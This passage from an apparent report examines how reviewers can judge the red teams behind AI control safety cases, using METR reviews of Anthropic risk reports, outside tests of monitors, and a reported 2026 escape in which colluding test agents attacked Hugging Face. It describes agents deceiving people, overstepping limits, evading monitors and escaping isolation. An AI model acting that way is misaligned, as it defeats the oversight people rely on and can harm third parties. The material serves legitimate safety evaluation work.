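The most useful finding for a regulator may be that the team members, between them, noticed many of their later concerns when they first read the case independently, before any structured analysis. Those with more experience of AI and safety work found the problems more readily. Barrett and colleagues think that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. A regulator with few staff could likewise begin with some experienced readers and the power to send a case back.

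### From inability to control

After the first reading, the team also noted some confusion about what kind of argument Google DeepMind was making. The company called it an inability argument, but a model needs stealth only if someone is watching it, so part of the case relied on oversight, which is a control measure.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) rebuilds the same case to rely mainly on control, which makes many defeaters that would be fatal to an inability argument alone matter less. This is right, but the case then depends on the tests of the safeguards, and doubts about whether the tests were hard enough for the model become doubts about whether the red team was good enough.

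The two works also treat open defeaters differently. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* treats an open defeater as a place where the developer needs more evidence or argument, not as a sign that the case will fail. Barrett and colleagues hold that nobody can accept the remaining risk while defeaters are unanswered. A draft can reasonably contain open defeaters, but the stricter standard suits the decision whether to approve the system.

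### A worked example: "our red team was strong enough"

Suppose the company with the software-maintenance model writes in its safety case, "Our red team was strong enough." A reviewer using Assurance 2.0 would first ask for a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "The team that attacked version 3 of the safeguards from March to May would probably have found any way past them that the model could find with its present permissions." Four smaller claims would support it, one each for the team's skill, information, resources and freedom. The argument connecting them would be that a team with all four would have found a serious hole if there was one.

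The reviewer then looks for reasons to doubt the claims and the argument. These are the main ones, with the evidence that would answer each.

| Doubt | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| "Strong enough" has no fixed meaning | A standard that the company wrote down before the test, such as a minimum share of planted weaknesses found |
| The team attacked a different system from the one in use | Dated records of the model version, monitors and permissions in both |
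| The team has never beaten safeguards that others believed sound | Its past successes, confirmed by the owners of those safeguards |
| The model would know more than the team did | A comparison of everything the model can read or remember with everything the team received |
| The 200 attempts were variations on a few ideas | The full log of attempts, sorted by approach by someone outside the team |
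| The team's AI attacker held back, or nobody elicited its full ability | The record of elicitation work, and the attacker's results against deliberately weakened safeguards |
| The rules excluded the most promising attacks | The rules, every request the company refused, and private interviews with team members |
| The team stopped because time ran out | The dates of its discoveries and its list of untried ideas |
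| The company counted successes as failures | Success criteria dated before the test, and a sample of attempts rescored by an outsider |
| Even a team with skill, information, resources and freedom could miss a serious hole | Results from a second team with a different background, plus an estimate of the remaining risk and the name of the person who accepted it |

The team's clean record is missing from the right-hand column because it does not help with any of these doubts. It even counts slightly against the claim. In the earlier example, where the odds of a serious hole were even, the specialists would find nothing 55% of the time and the engineers 95% of the time. A reviewer who initially thought the two teams equally likely to have done the work should, on learning that no attack succeeded, lower the probability that it was the specialists from 50% to 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.95), or about 37%.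 Evidence that the team was strong therefore has to come from something other than the result the company wants to rely on.

Ordinary records can settle several of the doubts, including those about versions, rules and dates, and a company that ran a serious exercise should already have them. For claims about control, Barrett and colleagues ask developers for representative logs, monitor outputs, examples of failures and near misses, and evidence that the controls were running in the setting the case describes. The doubt about the AI attacker takes more work to settle because it requires an extra experiment, which the company may not have run. The last doubt in the table never goes away entirely, so a named person has to take responsibility for it.

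A reviewer could also write a counter-case arguing that the red team would have found no successful attack whether or not the safeguards worked. The evidence might be that the team had a week, tried three approaches and used an AI attacker that also failed against weakened safeguards. The company could rebut this by pointing to a result that would have been different if the safeguards had been bad. If it cannot find one, the reviewer can reject the red team's evidence without knowing of a flaw in the safeguards.

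### METR's first review, with unpublished evidence

In August 2025 Anthropic gave METR a draft report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic defined sabotage as misaligned, autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low. METR had received an unredacted version of the report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from tests of the models' alignment, and written and spoken answers to its questions.

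METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. One assumption was that METR had been told everything researchers would consider essential for judging the most a model could do. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, then sought interviews with staff who had not seen them, to check for misrepresentation. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one volunteer. It noticed no substantial inconsistency, but a single interview is a very limited check on the company's answers.

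The checklist did lead to a correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This matters for control because monitors read the chain of thought, and a model punished in training for suspicious reasoning may learn to leave it out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Readers of the published text could not have discovered this, and Anthropic seems not to have known it either. A company could also sincerely but wrongly state that its red team worked without restrictions, and the mistake might come to light only when someone asks for the list of refused requests.

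Part of Anthropic's evidence that it would notice misalignment came from exercises, including the one by Marks and colleagues, in which auditors looked for an objective that others had hidden in a model. METR thought these results might be overstated, because the hidden behaviour was so broad, common and easy to trigger that finding it was unsurprising and showed little about whether the auditors would catch something rare or subtle. The same objection applies to planted weaknesses, and Musa and his colleagues had made a similar complaint about planted software errors.

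An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic responded with revisions or explanations, the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. METR could not directly verify some matters, including Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for the newer model, which it had to take largely on trust.

### How METR graded the report on Claude Opus 4.6

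Anthropic's next report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) makes three separate judgements about each major claim. The first, adequacy of information, is whether the developer explains its evidence clearly and includes everything it could easily share. The second, analytical rigour, is whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer is realistic about its strength. The third is whether METR agrees with the claim, based on evidence from any source, including its own tests.

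The first two judgements use three grades. "Sufficient" means that METR found no issues or only minor ones. A "significant issue" creates real uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the report's main conclusion. A "critical issue" would make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. METR gave no critical grades. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible" and found the information sufficient, but it found significant issues with the rigour of that conclusion.

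Separate grades partly solve the dilemma Shlegeris described, because a reviewer can estimate the risk honestly and still penalise a developer for arguing badly. When judging a red team, a reviewer might conclude that the safeguards probably hold but that the red team's report is a poor reason to think so.

The review took only three weeks. Anthropic shared its draft report with METR on 11 February 2026. METR asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, some of which took several exchanges, and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. The next day METR submitted its reviews of both versions to Anthropic for a check before release. Anthropic could have vetoed their publication. METR also examined the redacted passages and concluded that they had little influence on its view.

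Barrett's team spent three months on a shorter exchange and reached a much harsher verdict, partly because it had to reconstruct things that METR could ask about, such as what system the case covered. The two groups also set different standards. Barrett's team began by trying to show that the system was unsafe, and asked whether the document could justify a high-stakes decision. METR asked whether the conclusion was true, and could draw on its own measurements of the model. METR also admitted that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer judging a control safety case before the model is in use will not have that reassurance.

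### Doubts about elicitation and a survey of 16 people

METR's two main objections were that Opus 4.6 might recognise tests and behave better in them, and that Anthropic offered very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. The second resembles the question of whether a red team was strong enough, because both are about how hard somebody tried before reporting that a model could not do something.

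Anthropic ran SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 did significantly better than earlier models. Anthropic described the score as an approximate upper bound because it had given the model a completely hidden place to reason. METR expected that further training could raise the score. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about SHADE-Arena but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in the report's other experiments. A reviewer of a red team should react the same way, because a mistake that makes the safeguards look worse than they are is still evidence about how carefully the team worked.

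Another test measured whether a model could misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it, but Anthropic itself judged that it had elicited the model too poorly to trust the results. METR also found no direct measurement, with full elicitation, of how well the model could reason without writing its reasoning down. Its own preliminary results suggested that the earlier Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring with its written reasoning switched off, and METR thought Opus 4.6 probably could too.

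The main evidence on the model's overall ability was a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The company reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools and scaffolding. METR pointed out that five had at first answered otherwise. Three had thought it likely and two already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. There may have been a good reason, such as a misunderstood question, but METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them and could not tell how much. It did not believe such a survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities, and it recommended more rigorous tests.

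The same thing could easily happen to a red team. If a manager asks its members whether they had enough time, and then goes back only to those who said no, the final answers are very weak evidence that the team had enough time. An external reviewer should collect the answers privately and keep the first set.

METR recommended that Anthropic red-team its own review processes, including its monitoring of Claude Code (the company's AI coding tool), its scanning of training environments for bad incentives, and its review of code changes. These are among the safeguards that would have to catch a misaligned model, and a written description can't show how well they withstand an attempt to beat them. A three-week exercise of this kind followed. METR also wanted Anthropic to monitor nearly all Claude Code activity, up from 10%.

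### What changed in six days

Anthropic's revised report came six days after METR's draft review. In its review of the revised version, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones, along with one that private correspondence had already settled. METR raised its grades for only one claim, Anthropic's argument that models trained under its current practices were unlikely to have dangerous goals. It moved from mostly agreeing with that claim to agreeing, and from finding significant issues of rigour to finding none. METR's overall verdict stayed the same.

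Most of the issues that disappeared were ones that better writing could fix. For example, METR had asked Anthropic to spell out its reasoning about the poisoning of training data and to separate two claims that it had run together. A few of the issues that remained also needed only extra text, such as a statement that Anthropic's conclusions held only if no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. But METR's main doubts, about tests that the model might recognise, weak elicitation and the survey, called for new experiments or analysis, and they remained, as one would expect after six days' work. This suggests checking whether a developer has answered doubts about its red team with new work or only by rewriting paragraphs, which leaves the red team no stronger.

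In a post accompanying the two reviews, METR (2026) recommended reading the first, because it covered the report as METR originally received it. Regulators should likewise ask for the first draft of a company's claims about its red team, because it shows what the company thought was good enough before anyone objected.

### Whether safety cases come too late

Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that AI developers tend to write safety cases after building the system, to justify releasing it. In older industries the case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. They compare AI models with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout their development. Tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one part of the argument that it is safe. A case that begins with the final tests risks becoming what safety engineers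 call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

One of their remedies, which Barrett and colleagues also ask for, is a hazard log, a running record of the dangers a developer has identified, which can be linked to the actions it has taken to reduce each one. A log would be especially useful for judging a red team if the developer began it before the tests, because the reviewer could compare the attacks the developer feared at the time with those the team tried. If the developer had worried about a particular route for a year and the red team never attempted it, the reviewer would want to know who decided that. The log would also make it harder to describe the exercise afterwards in a way that suits the results.

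The comparison with engines is limited because engineers understand fairly well how a part's design affects its chance of breaking, while nobody understands nearly as well how a training decision affects a model's goals. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly on such uncertain systems. A control safety case also assumes the worst about the model, however carefully its developer trained it. The history of the safeguards therefore matters most for control, including their earlier versions, the attacks that beat them, and what the developer changed in response. Safeguards that have been through several rounds of successful attacks and repairs deserve more confidence than ones that a team attacked only once, just before launch, and failed to beat.

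### Attacks missing from the record

A careful reader can find gaps in a red team's record, claims that go beyond its tests, and figures that do not match the underlying logs. Finding an attack that the red team never considered is harder. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers write their own list of routes to harm before they study the developer's, so that it does not shape their thinking. Their team developed four, one of which started with an employee giving a model far more access than its task requires. The model would then need little or no stealth, so a test of its stealth would not reveal the danger.

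Reviewers of a red team could do the same with the safeguards. Before opening the red team's report, each reviewer would list, alone, the ways a model might try to get past safeguards of this type. The reviewers would then combine their lists and mark every idea missing from the red team's log of attempts. This would take perhaps a few days and require no access to the system. It depends on which attacks the reviewers can think of, so they should not all share the red team's training.

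Reviewers also cannot tell from reading a safety case whether an attack the red team never tried would have worked. Suppose the reviewers of the software-maintenance model notice that nobody tried to exploit what the model remembers from earlier sessions. They can report the gap, and the company may reply with a convincing explanation of why such an attack would fail. But the company presumably found its other safeguards convincing too before it hired a red team to attack them, so somebody has to try the attack to find out whether it works.

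## What outsiders learn by running their own tests

A reviewer who notices that a red team never tried some attack can ask to try it. Outside testers mostly look for weaknesses in the safeguards, but they can also test the company's red team. If that team reported that no attack succeeded and an outside team then gets past the same safeguards, the reviewer knows the company's team missed something, without having to judge anyone's qualifications.

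### What a second red team measures

Suppose the company with the software-maintenance model gives an outside team the same unrepaired safeguards its own team first tested, and keeps its team's findings secret. The outsiders find eight weaknesses, two of which the company's team had also found. This suggests that the company's team finds about 25% of the weaknesses that exist. The calculation is the same as for planted weaknesses, except that nobody had to invent these. With only eight weaknesses, the exact 95% interval runs from about 3% to 65%, still well short of the 90% assumed for the specialists. If the two teams think alike, 25% is an overestimate. The two lists would also give a capture-recapture estimate of how many weaknesses both teams missed.

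A company will usually have repaired everything its team found before it submits a safety case. Outsiders who attack the finished system are therefore looking only for what the team missed, and a reviewer can learn a lot from a single serious hole. In the earlier calculation, a reviewer who heard that no attack had succeeded put the chance that the specialists had done the work at 37%. If the outside team had a 50% chance of finding a serious hole when there was one, finding one would lower the reviewer's estimate to 10%, while finding nothing would raise it only to 42%.

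If the second team finds nothing, that is a little more informative about the safeguards, since the probability of a serious hole falls from 33% to 20%, assuming the two teams do not share blind spots. The reviewer also has to judge whether the second team was any good, though it was brought in to help answer that question about the first team. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* that the UK AI Security Institute found in November that the same retired monitor missed as little as 0.2% of sabotage in basic tests and 23% when the attacks were better prepared.

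For a fair comparison between the teams, the company should deposit its own team's findings with a third party before the outsiders start, so that nobody can later claim to have already known about a weakness. Someone neutral has to decide whether two differently worded findings describe the same weakness. The reviewer should also compare how much time, information and knowledge of the system each team had. If the outsiders received documents that the company's team never saw, the team may have missed a weakness for lack of information, and the remedy is to give it those documents. If the outsiders had less time and knew the system less well but still found a weakness the company's team missed, the company probably needs different people.

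### One researcher in three weeks

In March 2026 METR reported that one of its researchers had spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal safeguards, with substantial access, and had found several new weaknesses. METR said none of them severely undermined the main claims of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6.

Because the weaknesses were new, Anthropic's earlier checks must have missed them. One person can show this in three weeks, or even an afternoon, but it is harder to estimate how much that person missed. If a researcher would need six weeks on average to find a particular hole, and has the same chance of finding it each day until they do, the chance of finding it within three weeks is about 39%. With two such researchers working independently, the chance that at least one finds it rises to 63%. A second researcher would also bring a different background, so the test would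 depend less on one person's blind spots.

The statement that no weakness was severely damaging applies only to the weaknesses the researcher found, which were probably among the easier ones to find but not necessarily among the worst. The exercise also covered only some of Anthropic's safeguards. METR did not compare the researcher's findings with those of a red team inside Anthropic when it announced the exercise. A reviewer would need that comparison to judge the people who had tested the safeguards before.

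Security professionals raised a similar objection in October, when Anthropic gave six METR researchers employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected the researchers to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the company's documents. He is right if an audit means covering everything, which reviewers would need to do before approving a safety case based on their own tests. But they may need to find only one serious flaw to reject a safety case, and small teams have shown that they can find flaws.

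### Newer tests of company safeguards

Outsiders ran at least two more tests of this kind in the summer of 2026. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot test of an Anthropic safeguard that decides whether an AI agent's next action may go ahead. As part of the test, Apollo inserted misbehaviour of varying severity into records of real coding sessions, much as one might plant weaknesses to test a red team. Anthropic implemented Apollo's recommendations. The pilot was meant to develop the method, so it does not certify the safeguard. Apollo expects to repeat such tests whenever a developer releases a new version of a monitor or its models become riskier. Developers update monitors and models at different times, so a test tied to model launches would miss some of the changes.

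In the other test, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to work at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, with deep access to its internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's AI agents. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

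The researchers judged the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. When the results appeared on 22 October, they applied to a version that was three months old. Neither OpenAI, in a safety case, nor a critic could fairly cite them as evidence of whether the current monitoring works. Someone would have to test the repaired system, preferably with attacks that the people who made the repairs had not seen.

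This exercise also measured coverage, which attacking a monitor cannot do. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that the researchers estimated only about 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring. If a red team had shown that a monitor catches 99% of the attacks it sees, and attacks were spread evenly across all activity, that coverage would mean catching between 74% and 93% of attacks overall. A model that could tell which activity was unmonitored would evade detection more often. Even an excellent red team can leave this gap if its instructions are to attack the monitor and nobody asks how often the monitor is running.

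### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had already attempted something broader in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company and then the public one. The terms allowed a company to withdraw silently during the process.

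METR organised the evidence as a detective might, into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what went into each.

- Means are the harmful actions that the agents could take. METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Where progress was cheap to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.
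- For motive, METR collected real incidents from public documents, from the companies' private reports and from its own tests, in which agents had sometimes cheated. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to seem to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.
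- Opportunity depends on the safeguards. The most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR thought that monitoring this reasoning was likely to work. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and it was possible to disable or fool it.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months, as the agents became more capable.

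The part about means is the most useful to a reviewer of a red team. METR found that in early 2026 the companies' best agents were poor at stealth and at anticipating an adversary, which are much of what subverting safeguards takes. This is evidence, though not proof, that a red team could outdo the model, as Balesni and colleagues required. An agent might have hidden its skill, but that would have been harder than usual because METR could read its reasoning. A developer defending a human red team at that time could have cited these results, but would have needed new ones by the end of the year.

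METR also thought that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors, even where a person could do so with modest effort. A monitor can read a model's planning, but it does not normally see a human tester's notes. A human red team that plans in private therefore has an advantage over the model, so the team's failures are more reassuring and its successes less alarming. Models would gain the same advantage if they learned to plan attacks without writing anything down.

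METR had less evidence about opportunity. For Anthropic, it could draw on its researcher's three weeks of testing. It had no comparable test of the safeguards at Google, Meta or OpenAI, and relied much more on what those companies told it about their monitoring. METR considered the companies' own red teaming as evidence of how models behave, but it did not publish a verdict on whether any company's red team was good enough.

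METR tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. As of 5 November, it had not listed one among its publications, but it had reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

### What the government institutes have tested

Governments have done some of the longest-running outside tests of safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until GPT-5's release that August. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off individual protections so that the testers could examine the rest separately. The teams met about once a week. The institute attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened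 them, and the institute attacked again. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It found two new vulnerabilities and at first believed that attackers could not exploit them. Further analysis showed that they could, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of hearing about them. A team that ran out of time after the first analysis would have reported that neither vulnerability could be exploited.

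Anthropic worked with US CAISI and UK AISI on the filters it uses to detect misuse of its models, both before and after the models were deployed. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the company gave the testers several early versions of the filters, models with levels of protection ranging from none to full, and direct access to the filters' scores. Anthropic and the testers were in contact every day during critical phases. One of the testers' findings led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because it judged that fixing only that flaw would leave others of the same type.

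In all this work the institutes judged the developers' safeguards but not their red teams. The AI Security Institute says the work is meant to improve governments' understanding of AI risks and to help developers strengthen their security. NIST (2025) likewise describes CAISI's part as identifying security issues and improving the measurement of AI security. Anthropic comes closest to reporting a judgement on its own testing when it credits the institutes with pointing out where its assumptions might need more evidence. The safeguards were also meant to stop people from misusing a model, whereas a control safety case concerns a model that attacks from inside the company. An institute that is good at testing safeguards against misuse would have to show that it is also good at testing safeguards against such a model.

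The institutes could have learned about the red teams with little extra work. OpenAI says that its other internal and external testing of the biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns, but it does not say how many of the weaknesses in the institute's reports those testers had already found. Anthropic gave the government testers a list of documented vulnerabilities. This helps if the aim is to strengthen the safeguards, because the testers don't spend time finding known flaws again, but it makes the overlap between the two teams' findings impossible to measure. A regulator that wanted to check the red team would give the testers the list only after they had worked without it for the first few weeks.

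An institute that attacks many companies' systems also gets a sense of how hard each one is to beat. Computer Weekly reported that UK testers got past every system they examined, but that the time they needed to find an attack that worked across a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours over successive model generations. With OpenAI, the institute reported that by the end such attacks required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings during development. A reviewer can compare a company's claims with results like these. If a company's red team reports no success after two months and the institute gets through in an afternoon, the company should explain why its own team failed.

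Government testing continued in 2026, but less smoothly in Britain. NIST (2026) announced new agreements in May and noted that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing these models is the right way to find out how dangerous a model could be, but it does not test the safeguards. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the UK institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. In October, The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to a British minister who did not name all the models.

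A regulator that wants to attack a company's safeguards with a hostile model needs good safeguards of its own. The UK institute also had an accident, reporting in August that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, and AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and adding real-time monitoring.

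Other outside testers often have only days. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had agreed on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had. A reviewer should expect a second red team on the same schedule to find nothing, and should read little into that result.

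### What the Hugging Face incident shows about earlier tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood produced the outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate with one another, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

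An incident like this is about as useful for judging earlier tests as a success by a second red team, and the attacker is a real AI system rather than a stand-in. A reviewer can search the records of those tests for the route the agents took. If the testers tried it and failed, the agents were better attackers than they were. If the testers never tried it, the reviewer would want to know whether they did not think of it or were prevented by the rules or the deadline. The records might also show that the testers found and reported the route but the company did not act. In that case the red team did its job, even though the public would probably blame it along with everyone else.

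One incident cannot prove that a red team was inadequate. The specialists in the earlier example would miss a serious hole one time in ten, and people tend to hear about the misses.

METR and Redwood could not make this comparison. They examined what the agents did and why, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and did not assess how OpenAI had tested the barriers between the agents beforehand. Their review also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies, and some earlier incidents during training. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they raised doubts about how OpenAI had put together the data and whether it was complete, OpenAI invited them back twice with fuller data, for a total of six days. By then they had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they described as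 "often-unreliable".

In late July, METR had set out what it thought such investigations should cover. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that its questions include which safeguards were active and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. A reviewer of red teams should also ask who had tested those safeguards and what they had tried.

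The investigation is still relevant to red teams because the agents cooperated to reach milestones that none could have reached alone, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. The simplest control safety cases multiply a success rate by a number of chances, which treats every attempt as separate. If a red team ran its hostile agents one at a time and the company will run thousands at once, the calculation leaves out what the agents could achieve together, and testing single agents for longer will not measure it.

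Outsiders had tested at least one of the models involved. METR published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, less than two weeks before OpenAI started the experiments that led to the attack. The attack does not show that this evaluation was wrong, because testing a model does not test the barriers around it. METR had also warned in the Frontier Risk Report that agents routinely overstepped their limits on hard tasks. Its findings in July fit that warning. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored.

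The general behaviour was familiar, but one of the investigators still called the incident "absolutely wild" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If it surprised someone who studies such risks for a living, a company's red team could easily have left it off its list of attacks too. A hazard log begun before the tests would show whether anyone at the company had thought of it.

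## How other industries check the people who test their defences

Whether a red team misses an attack depends partly on who is on the team and who approved its plan. Regulators and certifiers of banks, secure computer chips and nuclear plants have dealt with both for years, because they also rely on hired attackers. A reviewer of a control safety case could copy many of their rules, although the people who wrote them had human attackers in mind.

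### Who may attack a bank

In threat-led penetration testing, hired attackers imitate the criminals or state hackers most likely to target a particular bank. They attack its live systems without most of its staff knowing about the test. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires these tests for the EU's most important financial firms, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the details. UK regulators have used an equivalent scheme, CBEST, since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*.

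Under the EU rules, an external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two other testers with two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. The testers supply at least five references, along with CVs and copies of their certificates. The threat intelligence provider, which researches who might attack the bank and how, always comes from outside the bank. If one company supplies both services, it must keep the two groups of staff apart.

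A bank may use its own employees as testers if the authority approves, but it must use external testers for every third test. An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the bank or its group's technology provider for the previous 12 months. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal. The same rule could stop an AI developer from adding one consultant to its own red team and calling the result an outside test.

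In Britain, regulators rely more on accreditation and examinations. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* requires banks to hire testing companies that the Bank has accredited. Those companies must belong to CREST, a membership body for cyber security firms, and employ people who hold its qualifications. One qualification covers managing a simulated attack without damaging live systems, and another shows that the holder is very experienced in attack techniques. Certified staff sign off all major work. If a bank suspects that its provider is using underqualified people, it must alert the regulators.

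Experience and examinations are indirect measures of skill. Neither the EU regulation nor the CBEST guide requires anyone to measure what share of known weaknesses a team can find, which is the figure a reviewer of a control safety case most needs. Their requirements would still identify the weaker of the two teams in the software-maintenance example, because two engineers on loan from another project are one person short of the EU minimum and might well have no references to offer.

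Copying the experience requirement literally would be a mistake. Researchers only began publishing control evaluations in late 2023, so nobody has five years' experience of them. If ordinary penetration testing counted instead, a developer could easily fill its team with people who know little about attacking AI systems. A better rule would require both kinds of experience somewhere on the team but accept fewer years of the newer kind. The EU regulation lets a bank use testers who miss a requirement if it takes steps to reduce the resulting risk and records those steps. Most control red teams would probably need this exception for several years, and a reviewer could learn from the record what the developer thought its team lacked.

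### Twelve weeks and an agreed end

The active part of an EU test must last at least 12 weeks. CBEST has no fixed minimum, but its penetration-testing phase, including planning and review, usually takes about 14 weeks within a project of nine to 12 months. The Bank of England warns firms not to treat these figures as a preset plan, and wants them to consider an extension if the testers have not completed the planned attacks.

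Twelve weeks is long by the standards of outside AI testing. METR's researcher had three weeks, and SecureBio had four days. The tester described earlier, who needs six weeks on average to find a particular hole, would have an 86% chance of finding it in 12 weeks, compared with 39% in three.

AI developers could not easily copy the whole schedule, because they might have replaced the tested model by the time the verdict arrived. After the 12 weeks, the bank's defenders have up to ten weeks to report, and once the authority has accepted the reports, the bank has another eight to submit its summary. That adds up to 30 weeks, or about seven months, plus the time the authority takes. The length of task that leading models can complete would roughly triple in that time at the pace the UK AI Security Institute has estimated.

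The rule for ending the test is easier to copy. The bank, the testers, the threat intelligence provider and the authority's test managers must all agree on when the active phase ends, so a manager at the bank cannot stop the attack early just because the results look good or a product launch is near. An AI developer could promise an external reviewer to follow the same rule, even for a four-week test.

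If the testers get stuck, the small group of bank employees who know about the test can also give them information or access to help them reach the next stage of the attack. The term for this in the EU rules is a "leg-up". The Bank of England explains that its testers lack the time and freedom of real attackers, and without help might never reach the weaknesses further inside. Regulators agree to the help and the testers list it in their report.

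Control red teams have the same difficulty when safeguards work in layers. A team that spends two months failing to get past the first monitor has learned nothing about the second. With a leg-up, it could attack the second monitor as if the first had failed. A developer could measure its margin of safety in the same way. The report should give separate results for attacks with and without a leg-up, because a success with one does not show that the model could have got that far alone.

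CBEST also lets a bank immediately fix a serious weakness if threat researchers find one before the attack begins. The testers may then simulate the weakness so that the repair does not put them at a disadvantage. An AI developer could similarly fix what its own team had found and still let outsiders test an unrepaired copy, which would preserve the overlap between the two teams' findings.

### What the authority approves beforehand

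METR and Barrett's team reviewed safety arguments that the developers had already written. In the EU's banking tests, the authority is involved from the start, so it can stop a bad test before anyone spends 12 weeks on it.

The bank must send the authority evidence about its proposed testers before signing a contract, and it cannot hire them if the authority thinks they fall short. The authority also approves the scope of the test. The bank has to list all its critical or important functions and explain why it leaves any out of the test. Later the authority approves the threat research and the attack plan, which lists the techniques the testers may and may not use. During the attack, the testers report to the bank and the authority at least once a week.

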